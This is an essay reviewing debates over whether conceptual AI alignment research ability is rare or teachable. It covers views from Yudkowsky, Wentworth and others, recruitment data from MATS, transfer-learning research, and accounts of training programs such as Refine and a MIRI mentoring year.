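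A commenter on *AGI Ruin* took Yudkowsky's main complaint to be that nobody else was adding new items to its list. The commenter's best counterexample was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about training that accidentally produces a system with goals of its own. The commenter admired the paper but remembered it as a response to earlier prompting, and guessed that Yudkowsky saw it as a publishable version of something he already knew. The commenter also doubted that Yudkowsky had started from nothing, because that fits poorly with his autobiographical essays. If prompted work doesn't count, progress is rare partly by definition, even though people can do the work of a strong researcher after someone prompts them.

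Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, as Bob does in his story, and that even those who start on a hard problem tend to flinch from it. He imagines a newcomer, Carol, who is studying the latent-knowledge problem and notices that tampering with sensors can make a failure undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth considers this her first thought about the real problem, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds goes back to something easier. She may tell people that she is making a simplifying assumption, or that future AI systems will handle the rest. Most often she doesn't think about the switch, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

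One reader doubted that this happens, arguing that people in the field reward anyone who presents a new difficulty. Another replied that five years earlier, researchers had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field's work misses the point, and refers anyone who disagrees to other essays. Many of his critics don't accept this assumption. One reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth dismisses is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on. Another commenter took the opposite view to Wentworth's, calling theoretical work a castle in the clouds and saying that alignment research only became grounded when people began experimenting on real models. This commenter thought the field's great mistake was waiting so long to do so. Anyone who agrees with this commenter will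 think Wentworth has counted the wrong people as successful.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, sympathised with much of the criticism but thought Wentworth was holding the field to an impossible standard. He argued that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted this but replied that in alignment the poor work is also what spreads. Gao answered that the same was once true of research on making AI more capable. He said that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and that almost nobody noticed the paper showing that such models improve predictably as they grow.

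This exchange ended in more agreement than the postmortem would suggest. Gao said that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might lead to a real solution. Wentworth agreed, and said that with about ten times as much time as the world seems to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. This is a large concession, because it implies that a sizeable group of researchers, most of them not selected for a rare gift, may be making progress on what he considers the hard part, and that their main problem is a lack of time.

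It also isn't clear that many people have tried. A commenter who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years said that few were facing the hard problems and fewer still had attempted anything. Another described making several attempts alone and without funding, each of which lasted months and ended in burnout, and felt that funders had failed them. Benson-Tilsen himself says that the most important problems attract less money and fewer mentors and collaborators. If most attempts last a few months and end when the person burns out or runs out of money, it is hard to tell from them how many people could succeed with ten years and a salary.

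### What are the few supposed to have?

Yudkowsky wants researchers who can notice a fatal difficulty before anyone has argued them into seeing it. He calls this ability an opaque piece of mental machinery and says he doesn't know how to train it into others. He guesses that it is related to "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system and seeing how it could break, and to a refusal to follow scripts, and he thinks it also involves being able to work in a chaotic field. These are mostly dispositions. A student who plays breaker in the builder-breaker game can practise finding flaws, but the game prompts them to look, and Yudkowsky wants people who look without being prompted.

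Wentworth thinks Carol mainly lacks tools from physics and applied mathematics that would give her a place to start. He thinks people need the intelligence and technical knowledge of roughly a "physics postdoc". He cares about the skill, not the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He adds that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, doesn't provide the same general skill. This is the transfer claim, whereas Yudkowsky's view is closer to the rarity claim.

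Benson-Tilsen asks for something closer to Yudkowsky's disposition. A researcher has to come up with attractive ideas, doubt them thoroughly enough to find out why they can't work, and question things that don't look like questions, such as what a concept is. He tells readers they may not be cut out for this and that it's all right if they aren't. But he is pessimistic mainly because of the problem itself, which he thinks is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done. He compares it to reaching the moon from the technology of ancient Greece. In this comparison, most theoretical work is like mathematicians amusing themselves, which would eventually lead to the calculus a moon rocket needs but would take far too long. He supposes some faster approach exists but says nobody he knows of has found it.

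So he considers making people more intelligent a better investment than alignment research. He also thinks it is more important to stop work on making AI more capable. If he is right about the difficulty, the strongest researchers alive may not be strong enough, even if the field finds all of them.

Wentworth's evidence is that physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start on them immediately. He was thinking of people like those he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. One commenter asked what had come out of the conference after half a year, and whether anyone had checked that physics postdocs make progress on the core problems rather than just stare at them for longer. A physics doctoral student who had followed the discussion for years also replied to the essay. They were willing to work for very little pay but had no concrete ideas to pursue,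 and thought ideas might come if they worked with somebody for a while. One student is weak evidence, but this student seems to have been looking for a mentor.

Several reviewers thought Wentworth was mistaking a difference of taste for a lack of ability. One estimated that 80% of the essay was Wentworth complaining that the average alignment researcher doesn't share his preference for physics-style approaches. Another disliked his speculation about the mental weaknesses of people who disagree with him. Even one of ILIAD's organisers, who was flattered by the praise, called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly and said that research on how AI systems think and feel might prove valuable although it doesn't suit a physicist's taste.

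Wentworth partly answers this by asking whether a piece of work is general enough to stay relevant once somebody has solved the rest of the problem. He says a lot of mainstream work plainly isn't. This is a better standard than whether the work resembles physics, but people have to apply it without knowing what the rest of the solution looks like, so they will again rely on taste. A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought that people with well-developed curiosity and taste could do great alignment work without ever attacking the whole problem directly. Such people might flinch from the problem as Carol does and still be useful.

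### Does the field recruit the wrong people?

Wentworth blames the shortage of able researchers on recruitment. He says that most newcomers arrive through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. The members are typically ordinary science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities, and he thinks they aren't skilled enough to see where to start on the problem.

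Reviewers said he had the facts wrong about MATS, a mentorship program that takes in many of the field's new researchers. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that only 30% of its summer 2023 cohort of 60 were students. Master's and doctoral students each made up 10% of the cohort, which leaves about 10% as undergraduates. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 48% of the following winter's cohort of 63 were studying for a degree. A commenter speaking for MATS said undergraduates made up about 20% of participants over roughly four recent programs. In the latest round, student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses and two websites.

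These figures count against Wentworth's description of who arrives, at least at MATS. They could still miss some student club members, since someone who joined a club at 19 may apply to MATS at 25 because a friend recommended it. The figures are weaker evidence against his claim about skill. Only 13% of the summer cohort, about eight people, already had a doctorate, and the figures don't show how many of those were in physics. If Wentworth's bar is right, most of the cohort probably fell below it. But the figures can't show that the bar is right, and without evidence that it is, his complaint about recruitment is weak.

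### Would Terence Tao be any good at it?

Wentworth would recruit accomplished people from another field, but Yudkowsky doubts that they would help. He warns in his list that nobody can pay famous geniuses $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He argues that these people proved themselves in fields where results quickly show who is right, and may do much worse without that feedback. They also chose fields where others could easily recognise their genius, even if humanity needed them elsewhere. Most of them probably lack the ability he is looking for, because it is so rare.

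Physicists fit this description fairly well. A theoretical physicist may wait a long time for an experiment, but can check a calculation against known results the same day. Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading are more likely to contribute than someone chosen at random. Yudkowsky and Wentworth could also both be right. If the work needs both a physicist's knowledge and Yudkowsky's disposition, very few people qualify, and most of the physicists Wentworth would recruit don't.

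Simon Skade, who studies alignment, turned the disagreement into a thought experiment in *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* (2025). Tao is a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and, by any ordinary measure, one of the most gifted people alive. Skade imagines him at twenty, trustworthy and keen to help, with Yudkowsky among his mentors, and asks whether he would achieve much more in alignment than anyone has so far or would lack something that no mentor could give him.

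Skade separates two kinds of ability. One is roughly what IQ tests measure, such as working memory and the speed and accuracy of mental operations. The other, which he calls consistency of world model, is the ability to build a deep understanding over years and notice even tiny inconsistencies in it. He suggests that Tao and John von Neumann are near the human maximum in the first and Einstein in the second. Very roughly, the first ability lets a person produce many ideas, and consistency of world model lets them tell which are good. He agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment is mainly short of the second.

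But Skade thinks that people can learn techniques that do much of the same job. In his tentative model, training doesn't simply add to what someone already has:

C = max(N, T)

Here C is the consistency a person can achieve, N is their natural level, and T is the level they can reach with learned techniques. Skade suspects that T depends partly on IQ. On an invented scale, training that can bring a person to 7 would help someone with a natural level of 4 but not someone already at 8. If that is right, the people who gain most from training are brilliant people with an ordinary natural level. Skade guesses that if Einstein and von Neumann had both had ideal training, von Neumann would have come out far ahead.

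One person who replied to Skade thought the missing ability might depend more on personality, culture or learning than on IQ. In this person's view, very smart people who work on the wrong thing haven't realised that they can use their intelligence to decide what to work on. If so, Yudkowsky would be right that hiring a genius is not enough, but the genius could learn the rest, since a friend could point this out in an afternoon. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that anyone who needs to be told this lacks the ability he is looking for.

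Nobody has run the experiment. Skade knew of two people aged 22 or younger whom he considered roughly as gifted as Tao, but neither had started working on alignment. He also says he doesn't know how far away good enough techniques are, and that those already in use often lack good exercises.

### How hard has anyone tried to teach it?

Yudkowsky says he tried very hard to find or make a replacement for himself before his health got worse, but failed. He doesn't say in the list what he tried. Wentworth, who had been more hopeful in 2022, says he tried training people "to some extent" and concluded that there was no substitute for years of technical study. Benson-Tilsen says he has mentored a number of people in several settings, with unknown success. These reports come from people who know the work well, so it would be odd to ignore them. But they include no numbers, and nobody compared the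 students with similar people who got no training.

Even a useful method could easily have looked like a failure. Suppose a method turned one student in ten into a strong researcher, which would be remarkable. A mentor who taught it to 12 students would still have a 28% chance (0.9^12) of seeing none succeed.

Mentors may also mistake disagreement for failure to learn, because a newcomer who understands a lesson and rejects it will choose the same research as one who never understood it. In one discussion of Wentworth's essay, a participant complained that they had explained what they saw as fatal obstacles in alignment to tens or hundreds of newcomers, who still chose research that those obstacles would defeat. An opponent asked why the participant was so confident in the obstacles.

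Several people in these discussions thought that the field had hardly tried to find or develop strong researchers. One was not fully persuaded that aysja's list of rare traits would be enough, but agreed that the people who bring newcomers into the field had not worked very hard to select for or develop those traits. Another complained that BlueDot, which runs popular introductory courses on AI safety, had dropped its theory module and now steered students towards experimental work at AI companies. A third pointed out that universities at least have a repeatable way of producing experts, which alignment lacks. Wentworth could agree with all of this and give it as his reason for preferring to recruit from physics.

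Yudkowsky's standard makes it unusually hard to show that training has worked. Once a teacher has explained the known difficulties, the student can no longer prove that they would have noticed them alone. The student would have to find a new difficulty, and experienced researchers would have to recognise it.

Benson-Tilsen's essay is mostly advice on training. He tells beginners to play builder-breaker five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, starting with five complete proposals for safe AGI before they invent one or two of their own. He tells mentors to keep their advice abstract, like a climbing coach who suggests trying a wider variety of moves rather than saying where to put a foot, because students have to find new ways of thinking. He also warns that reading alone can't give anyone the understanding they need. He presumably thinks practice helps, though he may believe that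 it only turns a tiny chance of success into a slightly larger one.

### Can anyone recognise the right people?

Even if progress is rare and depends on an unusual trait that teachers can't supply, spending the field's money on a search makes sense only if someone can recognise the trait. By Yudkowsky's own account almost nobody can, and his objections apply to searching as much as to training. He says that the field can't tell real progress from the rest, that funders can't judge the work without his close supervision, and that he lacks the stamina to provide it. He expects that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise.

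One critic doubted that any sensible profile of a great alignment researcher would have picked out Yudkowsky, who drew thousands of people towards the field partly by writing fan fiction. Yudkowsky himself has slightly more hope for a scheme with two separate kinds of payment than for hiring proven geniuses. Funders would promise to pay anyone large sums for good work once it was done, and would also give money in advance to people who seemed likely to produce it. The promised payments wouldn't require funders to guess who has talent, but someone would still have to judge the finished work.

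Wentworth's version is the easiest to act on, because outsiders can see whether someone has trained as a physicist. He would want the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that other researchers don't draw them towards easy problems. Benson-Tilsen has suggested something closer to wide sampling. When a physicist asked for advice in the comments on Wentworth's essay, Benson-Tilsen imagined the physicist living on $30,000 a year and thinking about minds from scratch, and spoke of the lottery ticket "that each person gets". If everyone has some chance of success and nobody can tell who will succeed, it makes more sense to fund many people for a long time than to search for a few.

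Another commenter proposed having forecasters predict how much MIRI will like a piece of research when asked about it in five years. Funders who trust MIRI would then support whatever scores above average. Forecasters could assess far more projects than Yudkowsky could read, but this would only help funders who already accept MIRI's view of which problems are hard.

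## The argument that conceptual skill can be taught

In 2022, two years before his postmortem, Wentworth thought training programs could save newcomers years. He was answering people who wanted to fund almost anyone willing to try alignment research. They reasoned like venture capitalists, who make many independent bets and expect a few successes to pay for the failures. Wentworth replied that the bets would not be independent, because most newcomers start with the same few bad ideas. He wanted funders to pay for getting people past those ideas. His case for doing so has four premises:

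1. Newcomers make the same mistakes in much the same order.
2. Experienced researchers got past those mistakes through habits that someone can identify.
3. Other people can practise these habits.
4. Practice shortens the time a newcomer needs to reach useful work.

If all four are true, a program can deliberately teach the conceptual skill that people now pick up by accident. It might still produce few strong researchers, because people can learn to do useful work without learning to find or reframe problems.

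### The same first ideas

Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest training an AI system to help align AI, for example by interpreting another system's internals, finding faults in its plans, or helping design an aligned successor. People who know the standard arguments less well suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. Those drawn to theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Wentworth's own first idea was of this kind. He guessed, from what he called very limited data, that newcomers take about five years to get from a first idea to something plausibly useful.

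The claim that newcomers share these ideas is more believable than the claim that the ideas are mistakes. One experienced commenter considered the first group of ideas reasonable research directions, and thought newcomers only went wrong in treating a whole research topic as a solution. Another complained that nobody had clearly explained why even a crude scheme, such as rewarding a system for making people smile, was certain to fail rather than just likely to.

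Wentworth answered that nobody will prove such things either way in a pre-paradigmatic field, so most people should drop whatever looks unlikely to work. He also thought newcomers often miss the point of a counterexample. They reply that the one failure described is improbable, but it is an example of a broad class of failures, at least one of which will probably occur. A teacher can explain that in an afternoon. But deciding what looks unlikely to work takes research taste, and experienced researchers disagree about these ideas. Debate, which Bob takes up in Wentworth's later story, belongs to the first group. If Bob is right to work on debate, a program that leads him to drop it has set him back.

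Wentworth calls the newcomer's progress a "Path", which implies a sequence of stages, but he describes only where people start. So there is some support for the claim that newcomers begin with the same ideas, but very little for the claim that they go through the same stages in the same order afterward.

### How people got past them

Wentworth thought the most useful habit was looking for problems in one's own plans. This is easier for people who have a second or third plan, because they are less attached to the first. He expected slower progress from people who spend their time on the technical details of one approach. He therefore guessed that researchers matured faster at Conjecture and DeepMind, where colleagues held quite different views of alignment, than at OpenAI or Redwood Research.

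Some of his other observations concern prior experience. Philosophers seemed to progress unusually fast, and he expected the same of people who had founded startups. He credited his own five years on related problems with saving him three or four years in alignment. He didn't recommend this as a shortcut, since it took more time than it saved, but it makes sense to recruit people who have already spent those years. These observations fit the transfer claim at least as well as the teachability claim.

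In a later discussion, one participant who believes in the value of practice could name only two people who had used it to go from unremarkable to reasonably impressive: Nate Soares of MIRI and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. Both had taught themselves a lot of technical material. They habitually stopped to look for a concrete example where most readers gloss over a step, and asked afterwards how they could have noticed something faster. The participant estimated that this took a year or two of full-time work spread over three to five years, about as much work as a degree. These habits are specific enough to teach. But two successes can't show that the habits caused the improvement, because nobody has counted the people who practiced them just as hard and remained unremarkable.

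### A summer with a dozen scholars

Wentworth trained about a dozen MATS scholars in the summer of 2022. One exercise, the Alignment Game Tree, turns builder-breaker into a group activity in which people write down proposals, list the ways each could fail, and then list possible repairs for each failure. The scholars also formed teams and argued about each other's ideas. They spent two days building a mental model of Wentworth so they could predict his objections when he wasn't there, and a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. Wentworth encouraged them to change problems and strategies, and most did so several times.

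Wentworth estimated that the program put the median scholar about three years ahead, because their project ideas seemed about as good as those of a typical person three years further on. If the average gain was similar, the dozen scholars gained some 36 years in total in one summer. A reader pointed out that if this was true, improving and expanding the training was probably worth much more than Wentworth's own research. Wentworth still ranked his research higher, since he thought the field could not grow very far without a paradigm. But he planned a larger program for the next round, and expected most of the exercises to work with many more people. The exception was the days spent modelling a critic, which he thought too demanding for most groups to copy.

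Wentworth called his impressions "very tentative and subjective", and he had no comparison group. MATS had selected these scholars, and similar people might have learned almost as much from a summer of reading and arguing among themselves. Wentworth also judged the results of his own exercises. The scholars had spent two days learning to predict his objections, so he would have objected less to their ideas even if they had not become better at judging alignment proposals. Judges with other views could have checked for this by rating ideas from before and after the summer without knowing which were which.

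When someone asked how to assess a different project, Wentworth suggested counting how often people switch problems or ideas, since people whose understanding is changing tend to drop old plans. He warned that the count would stop working if people tried to raise it. At MATS he had encouraged switching, so the scholars' many changes of direction may only show that they took his advice. Switching can also be a way of giving up. In Wentworth's later essay, Alice leaves the latent-knowledge problem for governance work, which would count as progress by this measure.

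By December 2024 Wentworth had decided that nothing could replace years of technical study. This doesn't strictly contradict his earlier estimate, because the exercises might teach people to abandon bad plans sooner without giving them the tools to make good ones. They would then be where Carol is, aware of the hard problem but with nowhere to start. The dates are harder to reconcile with his estimate. If the path takes five years and the summer saved three, a scholar who began that summer and stayed in the field should have reached plausibly useful work by about mid-2024. Wentworth was well placed to see whether this happened, and he became less hopeful. He may also have raised his standard for useful work, and he based neither judgement on a count of what the dozen went on to do. Still, the three-year figure now deserves little weight. His change of mind doesn't undermine the more modest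 claim that criticism helps people drop weak ideas sooner.

### Puzzles with one attempt

Wentworth's scholars practised on alignment itself, where nobody knows the right answers. Raymond Arnold, who builds software for an online forum where alignment researchers debate, prefers to start with problems that have known answers. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) he argues that people can get better at thinking about confusing subjects if they start with exercises where they quickly find out when they are wrong, then design exercises increasingly close to their real work. He began with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that need little formal mathematics. He worked on each puzzle until he was 95% sure of the answer, checked it, and asked how he could have solved it better.

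Another of his exercises uses *Baba Is You*, a computer game in which players change the rules of a level by pushing words around. People normally solve a level by experimenting. In the two-to-three-hour session described in *Exercise*, Arnold has participants plan the solution in advance and try to anticipate surprises. They write down every step with their estimate of the probability that it will work, and make two or three guesses about any part of the game they don't know. They then carry out the plan, hoping to get it right the first time. He designed the session for problems where experiments are slow or noisy, or where the first attempt has to succeed.

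In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), Arnold describes three junior alignment researchers who each looked at a level and decided that it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each then gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. When their plans failed, they picked new assumptions and again gave them about 70%, though one person went down to 60%. All nine of their predictions were wrong. If their estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of this would have been less than 1 in 30,000.

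This exercise is useful because players of the game discover their mistake within the hour, while people can make the same mistake in alignment for years without noticing. A researcher may need an assumption for a plan to work, gradually come to think it likely, and never reach the point where events prove it false.

The results show that the exercise can expose the mistake, but not that it corrects it. The three researchers were still making it after two failures. A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better overall. One member solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. But these were different people, so the better results could be entirely due to who took part. A third member of this group put his chance of success at about 50% on each of three attempts, failed every time, and came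 away unsure whether he believed in long-term planning at all.

Arnold also practised the method himself. In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), he lists habits that helped with both the puzzles and his job. They include working backwards from the goal, keeping at least three hypotheses in play, and distinguishing a vague sense of being right from an understanding so clear that any other answer would be surprising. These are one person's impressions of his own progress, and he wrote in 2024 that he had no result he could point to as clear evidence that the method as a whole helped.

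Some people thought he was training the wrong skill. Participants in one workshop called the exercise artificial because a researcher would always try things out first. Dmitry Vaintrob thought the obvious lesson was to avoid, if at all possible, having to solve a complicated problem in one attempt. He was objecting mainly to others who had concluded that alignment researchers should get better at single attempts. His advice is sound where people have a choice, but people disagree about whether alignment offers one. Some researchers expect that the first serious failure of a very capable system would leave no chance to try again.

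### Predicting what a mentor will say

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who often mentors newcomers, thinks people mostly learn research taste, though talent also matters. He compares learning it to training a neural network on too little data. A researcher can find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months to learn whether the project was a good idea. People therefore improve faster at small decisions than at choosing problems.

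Nanda's main remedy is to treat a mentor's judgements as extra data. Before asking whether to run experiment A or experiment B, the student predicts what the mentor will answer and why. If the prediction is wrong, the student asks what the mentor knew or noticed, then restates the reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees they have understood it. Students can also practise on published papers by guessing the method and results before reading on. Nanda also tells them to write down predictions about their own projects and check afterwards what they missed.

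Chris Olah, who also works on interpretability, suggests a version that takes even less time in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The student writes a list of research ideas, a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss any they still disagree about after some thought. Testing an idea properly can take months, so a student may get only a few results a year. Ratings are less reliable than results, but Olah thinks exercises like this can provide orders of magnitude more feedback. He believes they helped him and the occasional person he mentored. Neither he nor Nanda reports comparing students who used these methods with students who didn't.

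How much the method can teach depends on how good the mentor's judgement is. Suppose half of all ideas are good, and a mentor sorts good from bad correctly 70% of the time. A student who learns to predict this mentor perfectly will also be right 70% of the time, however many ratings they collect. Two such mentors with independent errors would be right about 84% of the time on the ideas where they agreed (0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)). So consulting mentors from different schools helps much more than consulting two who learned alignment from the same person.

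A student who copies a mentor also copies the mentor's mistakes, just as the human simulator in ARC's latent-knowledge problem reproduces human errors. In interpretability, both student and mentor eventually correct their mistakes through experiments. Corrections come more slowly in conceptual research, so Nanda's method should work less well there, although it may still be one of the faster ways to learn what experienced people know.

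### From quick feedback to none

Arnold's method depends on transfer, meaning that practice on one kind of problem improves performance on another. Psychologists call transfer between very different kinds of problem far transfer, and they have found it hard to produce. *No “far transfer”* (Fradera, 2017) summarises a review for the British Psychological Society which found that chess, memory training and music lessons mostly make people better at chess, memory tasks and music. The combinatorics course for olympiad students followed the same pattern.

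Arnold commissioned a review of this research from a writer called niplav, who published it as *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024) after about 20 hours of work. Some findings are more encouraging. In one trial, 895 Venezuelan school students took either a year-long course in decision-making or a different course. The decision-making students did better on several tests of general ability, by between 0.11 and 0.43 standard deviations, which is a moderate gain for a class that met four days a week.

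The most promising method niplav found was to encourage learners to make mistakes and think about them. A meta-analysis of 2,183 people learning software tools or programming languages compared this method with training that steers learners away from errors. Learners encouraged to make mistakes did better by 0.44 standard deviations overall, and by 0.8 when they had to adapt what they had learned to a new situation. But the advantage appeared only when learners could clearly tell they had made an error.

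That condition is hard to meet when teaching conceptual research. Puzzles meet it, but they are very different from the research itself. Real alignment proposals are much closer to the research, but people disagree about whether a given proposal contains an error. Builder-breaker comes closest to meeting the condition while resembling the research, because it uses real proposals and a good counterexample is sometimes decisive.

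The skill of judging one's own chances of being right may transfer especially badly. The review quotes a well-known book on forecasting as saying that bridge players' good judgement about their bids carries over poorly, if at all, to other subjects, although niplav could not find the study behind this. Within a couple of hours, Arnold got good at a game that trains people to give accurate probabilities, but he found that it didn't help much with predictions about things he cared about.

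He replies that he is not claiming practice improves thinking in general. Learning arithmetic doesn't improve unrelated skills, but people can use it wherever it applies if they also learn to notice where that is. In the same way, noticing that one is confused, or is avoiding an inconvenient thought, is useful in many subjects. This is plausible for habits that catch errors. It is harder to see how the puzzles in *Thinking Physics*, which come with their questions already written, could train someone to find the question. One critic pointed out that Darwin boarded the *Beagle* assuming, like almost every naturalist, that species were fixed, and asked what feedback could have led him to the idea that they changed.

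The critic also worried that people who learn to want quick feedback will avoid problems that don't provide it, or force vague problems into a precise form too early. Arnold answered that researchers already drift towards experiments on current systems for this reason, and that he wants to give the others something better than picking a direction and hoping they have good taste. Another sceptic admitted that Michael Faraday was a difficult case for their side, because his experiments gave him excellent feedback and he was also extremely good at finding the next question in a young science.

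Arnold has proposed an experiment that could partly settle whether conceptual skill can be taught. A large group would work through hard problems from several very different fields, in random order, over a few months. They would record whether they expected each approach to succeed, and reflect afterwards on how they could have thought better. If practice transfers, people who meet a given problem late in the program should do better on it than people who meet it early, and better than a control group. Arnold later said this was still the right goal but expensive, and concentrated on whether his workshops helped people in their jobs. Even a positive result would only show transfer between problems with known answers, and alignment researchers need skill that transfers to problems whose answers aren't known.

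### When the mentor is wrong

All of these methods except the puzzles use experienced people's judgement, so they may also pass on experienced people's mistakes. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 account imagined a newcomer who proposes idea A and then idea B, hears why each won't work, and eventually arrives at something new. But the objection to B might be wrong, and the field might most need someone to notice that. The commenter thought the newcomer would be less likely to notice after talking to a mentor than after reading the same objection in a paper, because it is easier to keep disputing an objection in a paper.

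Others extended the worry to the whole field. The most talented newcomers will compete to enter a prestigious program, where they will all hear the same plausible case for the same error. One researcher suspected that alignment had already suffered from too many people consulting an imaginary Yudkowsky, which pushed them to think in a crude version of his concepts. If so, training could make each student better by the field's current standards while making the field less likely to discover that those standards are wrong.

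Wentworth replied that he gives his students very little feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to defer to him. He recommended doing the exercises among peers, with some reading and occasional advice from experienced people, until students look for the holes in their own plans. He had presented the days of intensive feedback as a way to build a "John model", so that students would keep his views separate from their own. He thought this worked because, when he disagreed with a student, the student would sometimes reply that their John model had predicted it.

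This is some evidence that the student still disagreed with Wentworth, who admitted that it was not quite evidence of a separate way of thinking. A student can reject a mentor's answer but still accept the mentor's framing of the question. Peers are also only a partial remedy. If most newcomers start with the same bad ideas, as Wentworth says, a group of newcomers may not see what is wrong with those ideas.

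Some established researchers go further and advise students to ignore their mentors. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, who thought most of his research mistakes came from listening to respected mentors' criticism. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, because people who ignored good advice and failed don't get quoted. He expected many doctoral students to struggle if they had to set their own agenda from the start, and others to thrive. The finding that scientists do best when they work on topics unlike their mentor's also fits a compromise, in which students learn from a mentor and then move on to a different problem.

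Benson-Tilsen attempts such a compromise in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He tells newcomers to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions, and to find out which ones. He advises them to be most careful about background assumptions, because people can spend years on research that follows from one they never examined. But he warns against questioning things for show. Someone who interrupts a lesson to ask what "alignment" even means may be asking a good question, or may be avoiding what the teacher is trying to tell them.

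He wants mentors' advice to be firm as well as abstract, and he suggests testing it by imagining that the student hears only the general rule behind it. If a mentor says to trust a particular expert on a central question, the student hears only that they should trust somebody on that question, which is probably bad advice. Telling students to try a wider range of approaches passes this test.

Abstract advice lacks the specific verdicts that make Nanda's method fast. A student who hears only "try more approaches" still has to work out which ones failed, and beginners are bad at that. A mentor might reasonably give specific criticism at first and less of it as the student improves, but nobody has tested when to stop.

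## What programs for conceptual researchers have reported

Several programs have tried to produce conceptual researchers and published accounts of how it went. The groups were small, and in most cases the organisers judged their own results. But the programs differed a lot in design, and some of the people involved have written frankly about what didn't work.

### Refine's zero out of five

Adam Shimi ran Refine at Conjecture from August to October 2022. He wanted people who would develop their own, radically different research agendas, as Christiano and Wentworth had. In Conjecture's call for participants, he offered about $3,000 a month plus housing, and hoped people would leave with an idea promising enough for someone to fund.

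He admitted five people. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Conjecture's published plan began with two weeks of reading and debate, half of it about how sciences make progress. Ten weeks of proposing and discussing ideas followed. When participants saw no good way to take an idea further, they wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise they moved on to the questions the discussion had raised.

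In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, written a few weeks after the program ended, Shimi scored the results 0 out of 5 against his original aim. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an idea. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity to bring people and resources into the field, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

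Five people are too few to show much. If each had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)^5, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 45%. At the usual 5% significance level, the result therefore rules out only success rates higher than that. If Refine could turn one participant in five into a researcher with a radically new agenda, which would be an extraordinary rate, a group of five would still have included none about a third of the time.

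Shimi also made this assessment very early, and the two ideas that looked conventional in November 2022 may have changed since. One of the five, Linda Linsefors, was still involved in the field in 2026, as a mentor at AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar, though this doesn't show what Refine contributed.

Shimi also listed real gains. Participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, got faster at writing or at revising ideas, and met many other researchers. All the participants said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end. He noted that other researchers had been negative, and that some participants had already worked in alignment, so they may have had part of this understanding before they came. Five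 established researchers, including Wentworth, had agreed beforehand to assess at least some of the work. Shimi's review doesn't give their separate verdicts, which would have been the closest thing to an independent measure.

He blamed the zero on three things. First, he had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community interested in better reasoning, which gave him no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. Second, he had not selected strictly enough for four traits: wanting to start conceptual work at once, coping with the hardships of independent research, generating one's own ideas, and being able to make mistakes and change one's mind. Most participants did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one. Third, he had spent most of the teaching on two of his own theoretical ideas and on feedback.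 He would now begin with explicit exercises, an overview of existing research, and an effort to find as many holes as possible in people's understanding of alignment.

Shimi's first two explanations are about selection and the third is about training. His result is compatible with the view that strong researchers are rare, since he may not have searched widely enough to find one, and with the view that the skill is teachable, since he may hardly have taught it.

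Shimi did not plan a second cohort, because a better version would have taken more work and he thought MATS was already doing well at producing conceptual researchers. He had also come to doubt the aim of training other people to find new agendas, because it leaves the hardest question, what to do about alignment, to the next generation.

### A year with one mentor at MIRI

Shimi had avoided pairing newcomers with specialists. In September 2022, while Refine was still running, three junior researchers at MIRI, Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, began nearly the opposite experiment. They set out to learn how one specialist, Nate Soares, thinks about alignment. Two people from MATS joined them around January, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a long conversation about the year, with added views from Gillen,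 Barnett and Hebbar and a short reply from Soares.

The team had little research experience. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and according to Kwa nobody else had done research for more than a year and a half. They started with the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the possibility that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. Later they tried to understand how an idealised goal-directed system would think. They usually dropped a problem after a few days or months because they decided it was too hard or irrelevant.

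Soares spent about four hours a day with the group for one week in six, or roughly 20 hours every six weeks. He withheld most of his detailed theories because he thought they might help people build more capable AI. In his reply, he said that Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group and that this arrangement was a compromise, since he had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much attention. The year is therefore weak evidence of what an eager mentor could have done.

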